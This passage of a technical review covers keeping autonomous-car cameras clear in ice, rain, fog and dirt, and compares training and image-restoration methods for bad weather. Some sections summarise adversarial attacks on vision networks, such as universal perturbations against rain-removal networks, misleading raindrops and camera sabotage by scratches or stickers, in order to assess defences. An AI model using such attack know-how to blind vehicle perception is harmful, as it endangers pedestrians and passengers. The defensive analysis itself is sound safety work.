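In a 50 km/h wind, a small flat surface loses very roughly 100 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air. A 10 cm² lens cover at 0 °C in air at −10 °C would therefore lose about 1 watt.

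Continuing snowfall can require more power. Suppose snow falls at a rate equal to 2 millimetres of water an hour. Flakes fall at about a metre per second, so each cubic metre of air holds about 0.56 grams of snow. At 50 km/h, the cover sweeps through 14 litres of air and meets 0.0078 grams of snow every second. Warming and melting the snow at that rate takes 2.8 watts. On a parked car in still air, a forward-facing cover would meet almost no snow.

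| Heater power | No heat lost | Wind at 50 km/h | Wind and heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 W | 163 s | 319 s | never clears |
| 3 W | 108 s | 161 s | never clears |
| 5 W | 65 s | 81 s | over 4 minutes |
| 10 W | 33 s | 36 s | about 52 s |

The last column is a worst case because it assumes that every flake in the cover's path sticks, when in fact the air carries many flakes around the car. Still, the table shows why a heater that works well in a car park may fail on the road. The 3-watt row is realistic for a commercial product, since the data sheet for Bopla's *Transparent foil heaters* gives a maximum of 3,000 watts per square metre, or 3 watts on this cover.

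Melting the ice also leaves water behind. Evaporating the 0.917 grams of water takes about 2,300 joules, seven times as much as melting the ice, or more than 7 minutes at 5 watts. A heater therefore clears the lens much faster if the water can run off, and it works best if it comes on before any ice forms. The patent *Heating Device, Camera System, External Rear View Device, Motor Vehicle* describes a controller with two power levels that depend on the outside temperature, one to melt ice and another to prevent icing and evaporate drops.

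Another way to save energy is to loosen the ice instead of melting it. In *Smart low interfacial toughness coatings for on-demand de-icing without melting*, researchers froze ice onto a coating to which it bonds weakly, then warmed the surface from −25 °C to −5 °C. For the ice on the example cover, that would take about 39 joules, compared with 354 to melt it from −25 °C. However, the ice stayed in place until a probe pushed it off, so a camera would still need a wiper or a strong air jet.

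### Heating the glass without blocking the view

The simplest heater is a conducting strip that warms when current flows through it. ITW Automotive's *Ring Style Heater*, made for cameras behind the windscreen, sits outside the camera's field of view. With any ring heater, heat has to spread inwards through the glass, which conducts it poorly, so the middle of the view will tend to clear last. The heater described in the European Patent Office's *Camera Heater for Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2019) also warms the air gap between the lens and its window, to prevent condensation as well as ice.

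A transparent conducting film heats the whole viewing area directly, but it absorbs or reflects some of the light. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Microwave-transparent metallic metamaterials for autonomous driving safety* that this is hard to avoid because the changes that let a film carry more current also make it less transparent. They got around the problem for radar by covering about 70% of a glass plate with copper, in a pattern that lets radar waves through. The plate reached 180 °C at 3 volts, while a mesh with copper on 5% of the area reached 46 °C. Visible light can't pass through the copper, so the design would block a camera's view.

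A very fine mesh is a better compromise for cameras. *Transparent heater with meshed amorphous oxide/metal/amorphous oxide for electric vehicle applications* (Lee and Hwang, 2020) describes one that transmitted 91% of the light and reached 130 °C within 5 seconds at 10 volts. Mesh lines in front of a lens are too blurred to be seen individually, but they might spread light from headlamps, as a scratch does. *Sensor Heat Relief* (Berman, 2020) describes a carbon-based heater from the Finnish company Canatu that needs no metal wires in front of the sensor.

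Some researchers have timed how quickly heaters clear a surface. In *Evaporation-Rate Control of Water Droplets on Flexible Transparent Heater for Sensor Application* (2019), Park, Lee and colleagues put a film of silver and metal oxide on a laptop's webcam. *Transparent Electrothermal Heaters Based on Vertically-Oriented Graphene Glass Hybrid Materials* tests glass coated with graphene, a form of carbon. The film in *Metasurfaces Leveraging Solar Energy for Icephobicity* (2019) contains gold and titanium dioxide and is heated by sunlight. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the manufacturer LG Innotek puts a self-regulating heater at the bottom of the lens.

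| Heater | Light transmitted | What it cleared | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, at 50 °C | 80% | Frost, then the leftover drops | 20 s, then drops gone within 78 s |
| Park and colleagues, at 100 °C | 80% | A lump of ice | 4 min |
| Graphene on glass | 73% | Frost | about 2 min |
| Sun-heated film | 36% | Frost | about 4 min |
| LG Innotek (company claim) | – | A frozen lens at −18 °C | 4 min |

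These times suggest that a driver who sets off with iced cameras should expect to wait minutes rather than seconds for them to clear. They can't be used to rank the heaters, because the amount of ice differed and none of the tests used a moving car.

The share of light transmitted matters most at night. Behind the sun-heated film, a camera would need an exposure 2.8 times as long to collect the same light. A 10-millisecond exposure would become 28 milliseconds, and the example car would move 39 centimetres in that time instead of 14. The film also produces no heat after dark and would produce little under snow clouds.

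Preventing condensation takes less heat than melting ice, because the glass only has to stay warmer than the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air condenses. The camera maker e-con Systems moved a cold camera into a warm room and saw condensation when the lens was at 18 °C but not at 19 °C. In another of its tests, a 2-watt heater took 11 to 12.5 minutes to warm a lens from a 0 °C chamber to 25 °C. A whole lens needs much more heat to warm up than a thin cover, so if a car drives from a cold street into a humid garage, its camera could stay fogged for several minutes unless the heater was already on.

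### Sprays, air jets, wipers and vibration

Heat can't remove mud and may dry it onto the glass, so a camera needs water to wash it off. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) describes a system from the car supplier Valeo that sprays the lens with warm water, which also clears ice. Some versions have an air blower to remove the remaining water.

Warm water delivers heat much faster than a small heater. If a wash uses 20 millilitres at 40 °C, the water releases about 3,300 joules as it cools to freezing point, ten times the heat required to melt the ice on the example cover. Most of that heat runs off with the water, but the rest reaches the ice within seconds. In freezing air, any water left on the glass can refreeze, so a spray works best with a heater or a blower.

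The main limit is the tank's capacity. Two litres would be enough for 100 washes of this size. Behind a lorry on a muddy road, four cameras that each needed a wash every minute would empty the tank in 25 minutes. *SoildNet* (Das, 2019), a paper on software that triggers such sprays, therefore emphasises not washing a lens that is already clean. Water also blurs the picture during the wash, so a car should avoid washing cameras with overlapping views at the same time.

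An air jet needs no tank. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, fitted a research car with a blower that sends a flat curtain of air across the lens. The whole system cost less than €100 and can serve several cameras. In December rain, they recorded a pedestrian with and without the jet, for 100 seconds each time, and compared the results with a dry recording:

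| Condition | Frames in which the detector found the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Dry | 100% |
| Rain, no air jet | 8.3% |
| Rain, with air jet | 41.6% |

The jet made detection five times as frequent, but still not frequent enough. If frames were independent, a tracker that needs six detections in a row would take about 330 frames to confirm the pedestrian. At 30 frames per second that is 11 seconds, and the example car arrives in 4.3. Without the jet, confirmation would take more than 30 hours. The three recordings were made separately, so the rain may have been lighter in one than in another. A second camera under a shelter would have shown how much of the remaining loss came from rain in the air, which no jet can remove.

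The evidence for wipers is stronger, because without them the detector that Walz and colleagues tested in spray almost never found the car ahead. A wiper also pushes away snow and slush, but it can't remove hard ice. Its blade can pass through the camera's view, and grit caught under the blade can scratch the glass.

A vibrating cover throws off drops without a blade. Sabry and colleagues mention a commercial ultrasonic unit that costs over €100, needs its own electronics and serves only one camera. In *Research on Effects of Dust Removal Using Ultrasonic Vibrators*, Li, Chen and Gao (2022) scattered cigarette ash and aluminium oxide powder on vibrating metal plates and found that a travelling wave removed more than a standing wave. A likely reason is that some points of a standing wave barely move, so dust can settle there. These tests used dry powder on metal rather than on a lens, and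 wet clay would be much harder to shake off.

Other researchers clean the surface with the drops themselves. In *Continuous Droplet-Actuating Platforms via an Electric Field Gradient*, electrodes under a lubricated surface pulled along a drop of rainwater, which picked up sand and dirt from 0.01 to 1 millimetre across. This is still a laboratory method. It needs a drop to work, and the lubricant has to last on the outside of a car.

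### Coatings

A water-repellent coating makes water form beads that wind can roll away, while a coating that attracts water spreads it into a thin film. On the untreated, mildly repellent surface of their heater, Park and colleagues measured a drop's height at 0.56 times the radius of its base. After they treated the surface to attract water, the ratio fell to 0.04. The flattened drop barely distorted the view behind it and evaporated faster.

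Water-attracting lenses do not always give a clearer image. *Transparent Metasurfaces Counteracting Fogging by Harnessing Sunlight* (2019) reports that strongly water-attracting surfaces distorted the image considerably when moisture condensed on them, while untreated and water-repellent ones lost clarity. This is compatible with the evidence in favour of water-attracting lenses if a single drop spreads into a smooth film but condensation forms an uneven one. Sabry and colleagues cite tests simulating driving through rain, in which water still affected the image with both water-attracting and water-repellent lenses.

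Coatings also wear off or get dirty. The review *Self-Cleaning* shows a drop stopping at a dried biological stain on a water-repellent coating, while a drop on a lubricated surface kept moving and cleaned the stain away. A squashed insect could plausibly stop drops in the same way on a car. Park and colleagues' treatment survived 30 days of heating tests, but these did not include grit, road salt or washing brushes.

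Peczonczyk, Misovski and colleagues (2022) developed a more relevant test in *Fouling and Cleaning of Transparent, Functional Coatings for Autonomous Vehicle Sensors*. Their machine repeatedly dirties and cleans a lens cover, and software measures the effect on image quality. They also artificially aged three fluorine-based coatings to find out how wear affects cleaning. The method detected differences between the coatings, so a manufacturer could use it to compare products. But it measures wear in a laboratory, and estimating service life in years would also require testing covers from cars that have been on the road.

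### Where to put the glass

A camera behind the windscreen benefits from the car's wipers and from being farther from the wet surface. On a windscreen 100 millimetres from the lens, a 4-millimetre drop would completely hide a patch only 17 pixels wide, compared with 55 on the example camera's cover, so part of the pedestrian would stay visible. The camera looks through a larger area of glass, so it has more drops in view, but each is less likely to hide a whole person.

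The larger area is a disadvantage in frost. At 100 millimetres, the camera looks through about 80 square centimetres of glass, even if the glass is upright. Melting a millimetre of ice over that area takes 2,600 joules, which a 40-watt heater would supply in 65 seconds.

Side and rear cameras usually don't sit behind a windscreen. Designers can recess them under a hood, but this keeps rain off only if the drops reach the camera steeply enough. At 50 km/h, a large drop falling at 9 metres per second reaches the camera at 33 degrees to the road. The example camera sees 18 degrees upwards, so a long hood just outside its view could stop that drop. At 100 km/h, the drop arrives at 18 degrees and gets past the hood. Smaller drops fall more slowly, so they get past it at lower speeds. A recess can also collect snow.

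The last line of protection is a replaceable cover, so that dirt, stones and wiper grit damage a cheap piece of glass or plastic instead of the lens. But someone can also mark the cover, as the SLASH scratches show. The cover has to sit at some distance from the lens, and marks there do more harm than marks on the lens itself.

### What each device leaves behind

The following comparison combines the test results with simple physical reasoning.

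| Device | Good against | Little or no use against |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | Ice, frost, condensation | Mud, salt, scratches, stickers |
| Warm-water spray | Mud, dust, salt, thin ice | Scratches, stickers |
| Air jet | Loose drops, dry snow | Ice, dried mud, scratches |
| Wiper | Drops, slush, fresh snow | Hard ice, scratches |
| Vibrating cover | Drops, dry dust | Thick ice, dried mud, scratches |
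| Coating | Drops, by changing their shape | Ice that has already formed, scratches |
| New cover | Scratches, stickers, worn coatings | Whatever lands on it next |

None of these devices improves the view through fog, uncovers a snow-covered sign or removes a poster from the road. They help most against the crudest sabotage. Spraying the lens can wash off thrown mud but may not remove paint or grease. It does not remove a printed film, and heating does not repair a scratch. Cleaning can help an attacker slightly by removing ordinary dirt that would have blurred a designed pattern or prompted someone to inspect the camera.

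### Waymo's winter hardware

The best-known cars with heated, self-cleaning sensors belong to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) describes an automated cleaning system with heating elements, which the company claims keeps the sensors clear so that a car "can continue serving riders without needing to pull over". Waymo (2024) had already announced preventive measures for every sensor on its sixth-generation system, which has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, and said it could adjust the cleaning equipment for colder places. Waymo (2026) adds that lidar and radar take over when a camera's view is limited. None of the three sources gives a clearing time, a failure rate or the number of trips cut short by a blocked sensor.

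The winter of 2025–2026 tested Waymo's hardware less than the company's plans might suggest. In March 2026, Waymo released footage from six snowy locations, according to PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026). The Philadelphia footage shows a car on a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, while the footage from New York, Denver and Detroit shows harder conditions. Waymo's cars in Philadelphia still had a person at the wheel. So did those in Denver, where the winter was warm and dry, according to Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026). Waymo could choose which footage to release, and driving with a person ready to take over doesn't show that the cleaning system is good enough without one.

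Waymo was running driverless cars in Atlanta in January 2026, when forecasters expected up to an inch (2.5 centimetres) of ice there. The day before the storm, the company had made no changes but said it would adjust its service as needed, according to AJC's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). A 5-watt heater would take 27 minutes to melt an inch of ice on the example cover, even if no heat were lost, so a heater has to prevent such a layer from building up.

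Waymo now faces a harder test in Denver, where it opened to the public on 1 September 2026, as Blyn (2026) reported in *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*. The city gets about 56 inches (1.4 metres) of snow a year, compared with less than 5 inches in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city. According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the company did not say whether the cars would drive in snow. In October, Waymo also began driverless tests in Detroit, as Kast and Grainer (2026) reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*.

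Operators can instead keep their cars off the road in bad weather. Zhang and colleagues describe a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan that stopped running whenever rain or snow required continuous wiping. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo announced it would pause its service in the area before a stormy Thanksgiving week. Pausing service also keeps cars away from flooded streets and fallen trees, which are hazards that lens cleaning can't remove.

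## Training on adverse-weather data and restoring images

A heater or wiper can clear the lens but not the air, so the perception system also has to work with images taken in fog and rain. Developers can train the detector on such images, or use a second program to restore each image by removing the rain, haze or snow before detection.

### Four sources of training data

| Training data | Source of the labels | Main difficulty |
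|---|---|---|
| Real pictures of bad weather | People label them | Bad weather is rare, and the pictures are hard to label |
| Clear pictures with synthetic weather | They carry over from the clear picture | The weather may not look real |
| Clear pictures with adversarial weather | They carry over from the clear picture | Each picture needs a search, which may find implausible weather |
| Labelled clear pictures and unlabelled pictures of bad weather | Only the clear pictures need them | The detector gets no correct answers for bad weather |

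The method in the last row is called domain adaptation. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a well-known example, DA Faster R-CNN. While the detector learns from labelled clear pictures, a second network is trained to classify pictures as clear or foggy from the detector's internal features. The detector is also trained to make this classification fail, so a car in fog should produce much the same features as a car in sunshine. However, this training doesn't guarantee that the features of cars in fog will match those of cars in sunshine rather than those of other objects. According to *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025), domain adaptation often works better than restoring pictures first, but less consistently than training directly on pictures of bad weather.

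### Average loss and worst loss

Training adjusts a network's internal weights, written θ, to reduce its loss L. With x for the clear picture, w for the weather and S for the set of allowed weather, the two goals are:

- Ordinary training: choose θ to minimise the mean of L(θ, x, w) over pictures x and weather w drawn at random
- Adversarial training: choose θ to minimise the mean, over pictures x, of the maximum of L(θ, x, w) over every w in S

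Suppose 100 patterns of drops could form in front of a pedestrian. Detector A has a loss of 0.1 with 99 of them and a loss of 5 with the last, where it misses the pedestrian. Detector B has a loss of 0.4 with every pattern, so it is usually slightly less confident than A but never fails badly. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it selects A, whose average is 0.15. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss, so it selects B, whose worst loss is 0.4 instead of 5.

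A is probably better for falling rain, where the bad pattern lasts one frame. B is better for drops that stay on the lens, or if an attacker can choose the pattern.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation. The most harmful weather pattern depends on the network's current weights, so the program has to search for it again at each training step. If a search takes ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as long. The search can also miss the worst pattern, in which case the network isn't trained to handle it.

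### Gains in synthetic fog and the cost in clear weather

Training on fog works very well when the test uses the same kind of fog. *FogDrive* compares detectors in a driving simulator that renders every scene in clear air and in three densities of fog. A YOLOv8 detector trained on clear images had an mAP50 of 69.2% in clear air, 56.1% in light fog, 45.9% in moderate fog and 27.2% in dense fog. Detectors trained and tested in the same density reached 69.3% in light fog, 71.6% in moderate fog and 64.7% in dense fog.

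A detector can do better in moderate fog than in clear air. According to the paper, this is because fog hides distracting background detail, while the labelled vehicles are all within 100 metres and remain visible. In dense fog, with 50 metres of visibility, some of the vehicles disappear. These are best-case results, because each detector was tested only at the fog density it had trained on. The dataset also has no labelled pedestrians, who are smaller than vehicles and would fade into the background sooner.

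A car needs one detector that works in both fog and clear air. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, measured what this costs for a detector that looks for drones in the sky. They trained one version on clear pictures and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones, then tested both at ten strengths of synthetic fog. The table gives mAP50:95, which also rewards accurate boxes:

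| Fog | Trained on clear pictures | Trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 51.5% |
| Lightest | 37.3% | 49.6% |
| Fifth of ten levels | 8.8% | 40.8% |
| Heaviest | 2.2% | 9.3% |

Mixed training lowered the detector's score in clear air by 5.2 points, a relative drop of 9.1%, and raised it in fog by as much as 32 points. Much of the drop in clear air came from less accurate boxes, since mAP50 fell only from 95.6% to 93.8%. The detector also missed 10.4% of drones in clear air, up from 8.1%, and 5.4% of its reports were false, up from 2.9%. Most driving takes place in clear weather, so a car maker would have to consider whether nearly doubling the share of false reports in those conditions is acceptable.

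The benefit almost disappears in the heaviest fog. Training can teach a detector to use faint contrast, but not to find a drone that the fog hides completely. The fog in this study is also crude, because it is thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones are, whatever their distance. With uniform fog, the detector trained on clear images kept 11.4% at the heaviest level instead of about 2%.

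An earlier study by Mai and colleagues, which Levy Birkental and colleagues cite, found a similar drop in clear-weather performance. It used a detector with both a camera and lidar on road scenes with synthetic fog. Mixed training recovered 26.7 of the 42.7 points lost to fog but reduced clear-weather performance by 8.2%.

### Much smaller gains in real fog

Nguyen and Le tested whether these gains carry over to real fog. Their own detector, FR-DETR, adds two modules to RT-DETR. One separates the detector's internal features into broad shapes and fine edges, then reweights them to make objects stand out from the background. The other uses the detector's first guesses about where objects are to strengthen the features in those places. This table gives mAP50:

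| Test pictures | RT-DETR, trained on clear pictures | RT-DETR, trained on bad weather | FR-DETR, trained on bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fog | 77.4% | 80.9% | 82.4% |
| Real fog (RTTS) | 46.2% | 47.0% | 48.4% |
| Intense fog, rain and snow | 9.3% | 19.3% | 23.4% |

Training on synthetic fog improved RT-DETR by 3.6 points in synthetic fog but only 0.7 in real fog, where FR-DETR's modules added another 1.4 points. The much larger gains in the last row come from a test in which nine out of ten images have synthetic weather from the same sources as the training images, so they are weak evidence of performance in real storms.

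FR-DETR's advantage also depends on the size of the network. When Nguyen and Le used a larger feature extractor, RT-DETR scored 25.0% on the intense-weather test and FR-DETR 25.5%, so the new modules added only half a point. The larger RT-DETR also beat the smaller FR-DETR. The modules slow the smaller detector from 54 to 32 frames per second on a data-centre processor, and a car's computer may be slower.

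A closer match between training weather and real weather should help. Levy Birkental and colleagues describe WARLearn, a method that trains the network to extract the same features from a clear picture and a foggy copy of it. It scored 52.6% on RTTS, 2.1 points better than the next method. WARLearn and FR-DETR used different detectors and training, so this result doesn't show that WARLearn is better.

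### Generated driving scenes

Developers can use image generators to turn a sunny street into a rainy one, with a wet road and a dark sky, instead of adding fog with a formula. But a generator may also change the objects in the scene. If it paints over a pedestrian, the label remains and the detector learns to report people where none are visible. If it adds a car, the car has no label and the detector learns to ignore similar cars.

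*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used an image editor that follows written instructions to produce 60% of one training set, split equally between rain, fog and night. The researchers had to correct invented content in the generated images.

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) tested whether training on generated bad-weather scenes improves a network's performance on real ones. Its method combines a driving simulator with two kinds of image generator and needs labels only for clear pictures. The researchers trained a network that assigns every pixel to a class, using clear pictures from ACDC and generated bad-weather versions. On ACDC's real pictures of bad conditions, the average overlap between predicted and true areas was 78.57%. The generated data brought a modest relative improvement of 1.85%, or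 about 1.4 percentage points, without requiring any real pictures of bad weather. However, the clear training pictures came from the same dataset as the test pictures, so the test did not also involve an unfamiliar country.

*RealWeather* (2026) reverses the usual procedure by starting with real videos of bad weather. It makes an artificially cleared copy of each video and trains a generator to turn the copy back into the original. The generator learns what rain and snow look like from real recordings rather than from a simulator. This could reduce the gap between synthetic and real weather, but more realistic scenes improve safety only if detectors trained on them find more objects in real storms.

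### Training on chosen weather

The best evidence that adversarial training can help against real water comes from Liu and colleagues, whose AdvRD program generates misleading raindrops. In each round of training, they added such drops to half of the pictures and left the other half clean. They then compared the resulting classifiers with ordinary ones, using generated drops and real water on a sheet of glass:

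| Pictures | Accuracy without drops | Misled by generated drops | Misled by real drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 76.1% → 73.4% | 64.5% → 29.0% | 92% → 69% |
| Chinese road signs | 98.1% → 99.7% | 72.6% → 18.2% | 54% → 27% |
| German road signs | 97.5% → 99.0% | 66.6% → 23.5% | 59% → 37% |

About half of the protection carried over to real water. For the Chinese signs, for example, training removed three quarters of the errors on images with generated drops and half of those on images with real ones. Accuracy fell on clean pictures of everyday objects but improved on clean signs.

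The rates for real drops are high partly because a five-second video counted as misread if the classifier got even one frame wrong. The study also lacks an important control, a classifier trained on ordinary raindrops, so the improvement may come from training on any drops rather than on the most harmful ones. The classifiers were tested on images shown on a computer screen, so the result does not show that a car would detect more pedestrians.

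*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a better-controlled comparison for snow on traffic signs. Two groups of classifiers had the same data. One group trained on it normally, while the other used a model of how snow changes an image to search for difficult examples. The second group was more robust in heavier snow, so the search itself must have helped.

Protection against one kind of disturbance often fails against another. Zhai and colleagues attacked three classifiers hardened by training on adversarial noise. A standard noise attack misled them on 7% to 16% of pictures, but adversarial rain misled them on 59% to 68%. Ordinary rain might also have misled them often, but the paper doesn't report this. Training on random disturbances can also leave a model poorly prepared for ones an attacker chooses, as He and colleagues found with random scratches.

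A detector trained on one density of fog works fairly well in another. *FogDrive* tested a detector that combines a camera with lidar. In light fog, it scored 87.9% after training on light fog and 85.4% after training on dense fog. It scored 89.3% after training on a mixture of densities, which had only slightly more scenes. In dense fog, it scored highest after training on dense fog alone. The differences would probably be larger for a camera without lidar.

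It would be unwise to expect training on one kind of weather to prepare a detector for another. Learning to recognise a faint pedestrian in fog does not teach it to recognise one whose legs are hidden by a raindrop. Until somebody shows otherwise, developers should include in the training data every kind of weather that the car will drive in.

### Restoring the picture before detection

A restoration network is meant to remove rain, haze or snow from images, and it usually learns to do so from pairs of clear and degraded images. A major advantage is that the detector does not need to change.

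Researchers normally judge the result by how closely it matches the clear original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the average error per pixel:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared error)

A higher value, in decibels, means a closer match. A second measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas and equals 1 for identical pictures.

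Neither measure gives a pedestrian more weight than a patch of sky. At the detector's input resolution, the pedestrian 60 metres ahead covers about 80 of 230,400 pixels. If a restored picture is wrong by 10 brightness levels everywhere, its PSNR is 28.1. If the network also replaces the pedestrian with the wall behind, an error of 80 levels, the PSNR falls only to 28.0. A network that kept the pedestrian perfectly sharp but made the whole picture 20 levels too bright would have a PSNR of 22.1, although its picture would be far more useful to a car.

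*FogDrive* found such a mismatch in tests. The researchers put three haze removers in front of the detector trained on clear pictures. DCP is a formula from 2009 that needs no training. DehazeFormer is a modern network, which they used both as published and after further training on the simulator's fog. These are the results in moderate fog:

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 12.9 | 0.71 | 45.9% |
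| DCP | 12.9 | 0.64 | 55.7% |
| DehazeFormer, as published | 14.3 | 0.74 | 50.1% |
| DehazeFormer, trained further | 25.5 | 0.86 | 55.9% |
| No restoration, detector trained on fog | – | – | 71.6% |

Further training made DehazeFormer's images by far the most faithful to the originals, but detection was no better on them than on DCP's images, and was slightly worse in light and dense fog. By SSIM, DCP's images are less similar to the originals than the foggy images are. However, DCP strongly increases contrast, which probably makes the outlines of vehicles easier to detect.

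At each fog density, the best method recovered 40% to 50% of the lost detection performance. Restoration can't do much better if the camera no longer records a distant car, because the network can only fill in the missing detail from the rest of the image. The restored image may look convincing to a person but still omit the car.

*SenseWeather* (2026) also found that these scores do not reliably predict detection performance. It restored images using either the camera alone or the camera with depth and infrared data. Adding the depth and infrared data improved the results of all five detectors tested, even though the restored images had a lower PSNR (13.4 instead of 14.3) and a lower SSIM. This evidence is weaker than *FogDrive*'s because *SenseWeather* measured detection and image quality on different sets of images.

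### When restoration helps

Restoration is most useful for a detector that has never trained on bad weather. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that restoration generally helped such a detector find drones, but that training on fog was more reliable. Restoration can leave halos and distorted edges, which matter most for small, distant objects. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues that compared restoration with training on real weather and on synthetic weather. That study similarly found that restored images did not necessarily give the best detection.

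Some recent results are more favourable to restoration. *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (2026) reports that its restoration network improved detection in both synthetic and real haze and rain. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), a network called ConvIR raised the mAP of the detector YOLOv10 by 29.4 points in synthetic haze (from 50.5% to 79.9%), but by only 3.5 points in real fog (from 42.6% to 46.1%). A version that combines restoration and detection more closely reached 49.2% in real fog.

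Nguyen and Le tested ConvIR on the same real pictures but with RT-DETR as the detector, and detection improved by only 0.1 points. The four other restoration networks they tried made detection in real fog worse, by up to 3.7 points. So a restoration network that helps one detector may not help another, and a manufacturer would have to test the exact combination it plans to use.

Restoration also slows detection. On Nguyen and Le's data-centre processor, RT-DETR handled 54 frames per second alone, but only 1.5 to 25 with restoration. At 1.5 frames per second, the example car travels more than 9 metres between frames.

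Restoration can also cause errors on clear days. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite work by Kumar and Chadha in which haze removal improved detection in fog but introduced artefacts and false detections in clear pictures. A car could switch restoration on only in bad weather, as the *Task-Driven Evaluation* suggests, but it would have to recognise the weather correctly.

### Defensive deraining

In a method they call defensive deraining, Zhai and colleagues used their adversarial rain to improve a rain-removal network rather than the classifier that processes its output. For each training picture, they generated several layers of adversarial rain, blended them in random proportions and added the result to the picture. The network then learned to remove this harder rain as well.

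They tested it with four classifiers in ordinary simulated rain. The figures are averages over the four:

| Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 97% |
| Rainy | 56% |
| After ordinary rain removal (PreNet) | 84% |
| After rain removal trained on adversarial rain | 87% |

Ordinary rain removal accounted for most of the improvement, and training on adversarial rain added about three points. A second rain-removal network gave almost the same result. Part of the extra gain may come from training on more varied rain. When the researchers blended layers of ordinary rain instead, they got about half of the PSNR improvement on one dataset and none on another. They did not include that control in the classification test. They also did not test the method against adversarial rain, so the experiment does not show that it stops an attack.

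### Attacks on the restoring network

A restoration network gives an attacker another target. *Potential Auto-driving Threat* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a "universal rain-removal attack", which slightly changes the pixels of a rainy picture using a single pattern that works on all pictures. People can hardly see the change, but it makes the rain-removal network's output much worse.

The researchers attacked one network, RainCCN, and had full access to it while designing the pattern. The attack lowered the SSIM between the network's output and the clear picture from 0.81 to 0.49, while random shifts lowered it to 0.67. Some of this loss is expected because SSIM compares pictures pixel by pixel, so moving the pixels lowers the score even if the network removes every drop.

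The effect on detection was small. After normal rain removal, the detector YOLOv5 made errors on 5% of objects. That rose to 9% with the attack and 8% with random shifts, so choosing the pattern deliberately added only about one percentage point. The paper gives no error rate for rainy pictures without rain removal, so we can't tell whether using an attacked rain-removal network is worse than using none. All the tests were in software. To use the pattern on a real car, an attacker would have to alter the picture inside the car's computer or build something that distorts light in the same way.

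Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested six rain-removal networks by altering the brightness of each pixel. The maximum change ranged from 1 to 8 levels out of 255. Changes of up to 2 levels were enough to ruin the output for software that assigns every pixel to a class. Pedestrian detection was less affected.

They also compared an attack that aimed to make the restored picture as wrong as possible pixel by pixel with one that aimed to change the features a recognition network would extract from it. For a network called RCDNet, the first attack left a PSNR of 13.2 and an average precision for pedestrians of 63%. The second left a much more faithful picture, with a PSNR of 20.4, but a lower average precision of 54%. The same happened with three of the other five networks, so picture quality alone can mislead an engineer about which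 attack does more harm to pedestrian detection.

The network's design considerably affected the results. When Yu and colleagues added a module to RCDNet that gives more weight to its most informative features, average precision under the second attack rose from 54% to 68%. The modified network also removed ordinary rain slightly better, so in this case the protection did not reduce picture quality.

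These attacks need control over individual pixels, which a mark on the lens is too blurred to provide. The threat therefore comes mainly from someone who has already broken into the car's software, and that person could delete the pedestrian from the list of objects directly.

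## Detecting an impaired camera and relying on other sensors

A camera can record too little of a pedestrian for the detector to find them, even when the lens is clean and the detector is well trained. The car then has to recognise that its camera is impaired and drive accordingly, or get the missing information from another sensor. Software that recognises the impairment is called degradation detection.

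### Finding the dirty part of the image

A common way to detect dirt on the lens is to divide the image into tiles and train a network to label each one, for example as clean, blurred by water or blocked by mud. Das's SoildNet, the software for triggering lens sprays, works this way. A single label for the whole image would not locate the dirt. Outlining every smear pixel by pixel would take far more labelling for little benefit, because dirt on a lens has soft edges.

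Suppose the example camera's image is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, divided into 576 tiles that are each 60 pixels square. A 4-millimetre drop on the cover makes a blur almost 390 pixels wide, which covers an area of about 33 tiles, or 6% of the image. Software that raised an alarm only when a quarter of the image was dirty would miss this drop. But the drop completely hides a patch about the size of one tile, which is large enough to contain the pedestrian 60 metres ahead. Tiles that show the road ahead therefore need a much stricter limit on dirt than tiles that show the sky.

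Software often can't tell dirt from scenery in a single frame, because a smooth grey wall can look like misted glass. It can compare frames while the car is moving, since dirt stays in the same place in the image as the scenery shifts. This doesn't work while the car is parked, when someone is most likely to tamper with the camera.

Fog is harder to recognise tile by tile, because the nearby road still looks clear and the pale tiles near the horizon could show an overcast sky. Measuring how far away the system first detects other vehicles may be more reliable. If that distance falls from 150 metres to 60 within a minute, something is probably wrong. Scratches like those He and colleagues designed are even harder to recognise, because every tile can look clean until a headlight shines on the cover.

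### Clean, warn, slow down, hand over or stop

If the lens is dirty, the first step is to clean it. If the same image tiles still look dirty after two washes, the cause may be ice, a scratch or a sticker, and the car should request an inspection.

Slowing down helps with both fog and dirt because the car needs less distance to stop. Suppose the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, starting half a second after the system confirms an obstacle:

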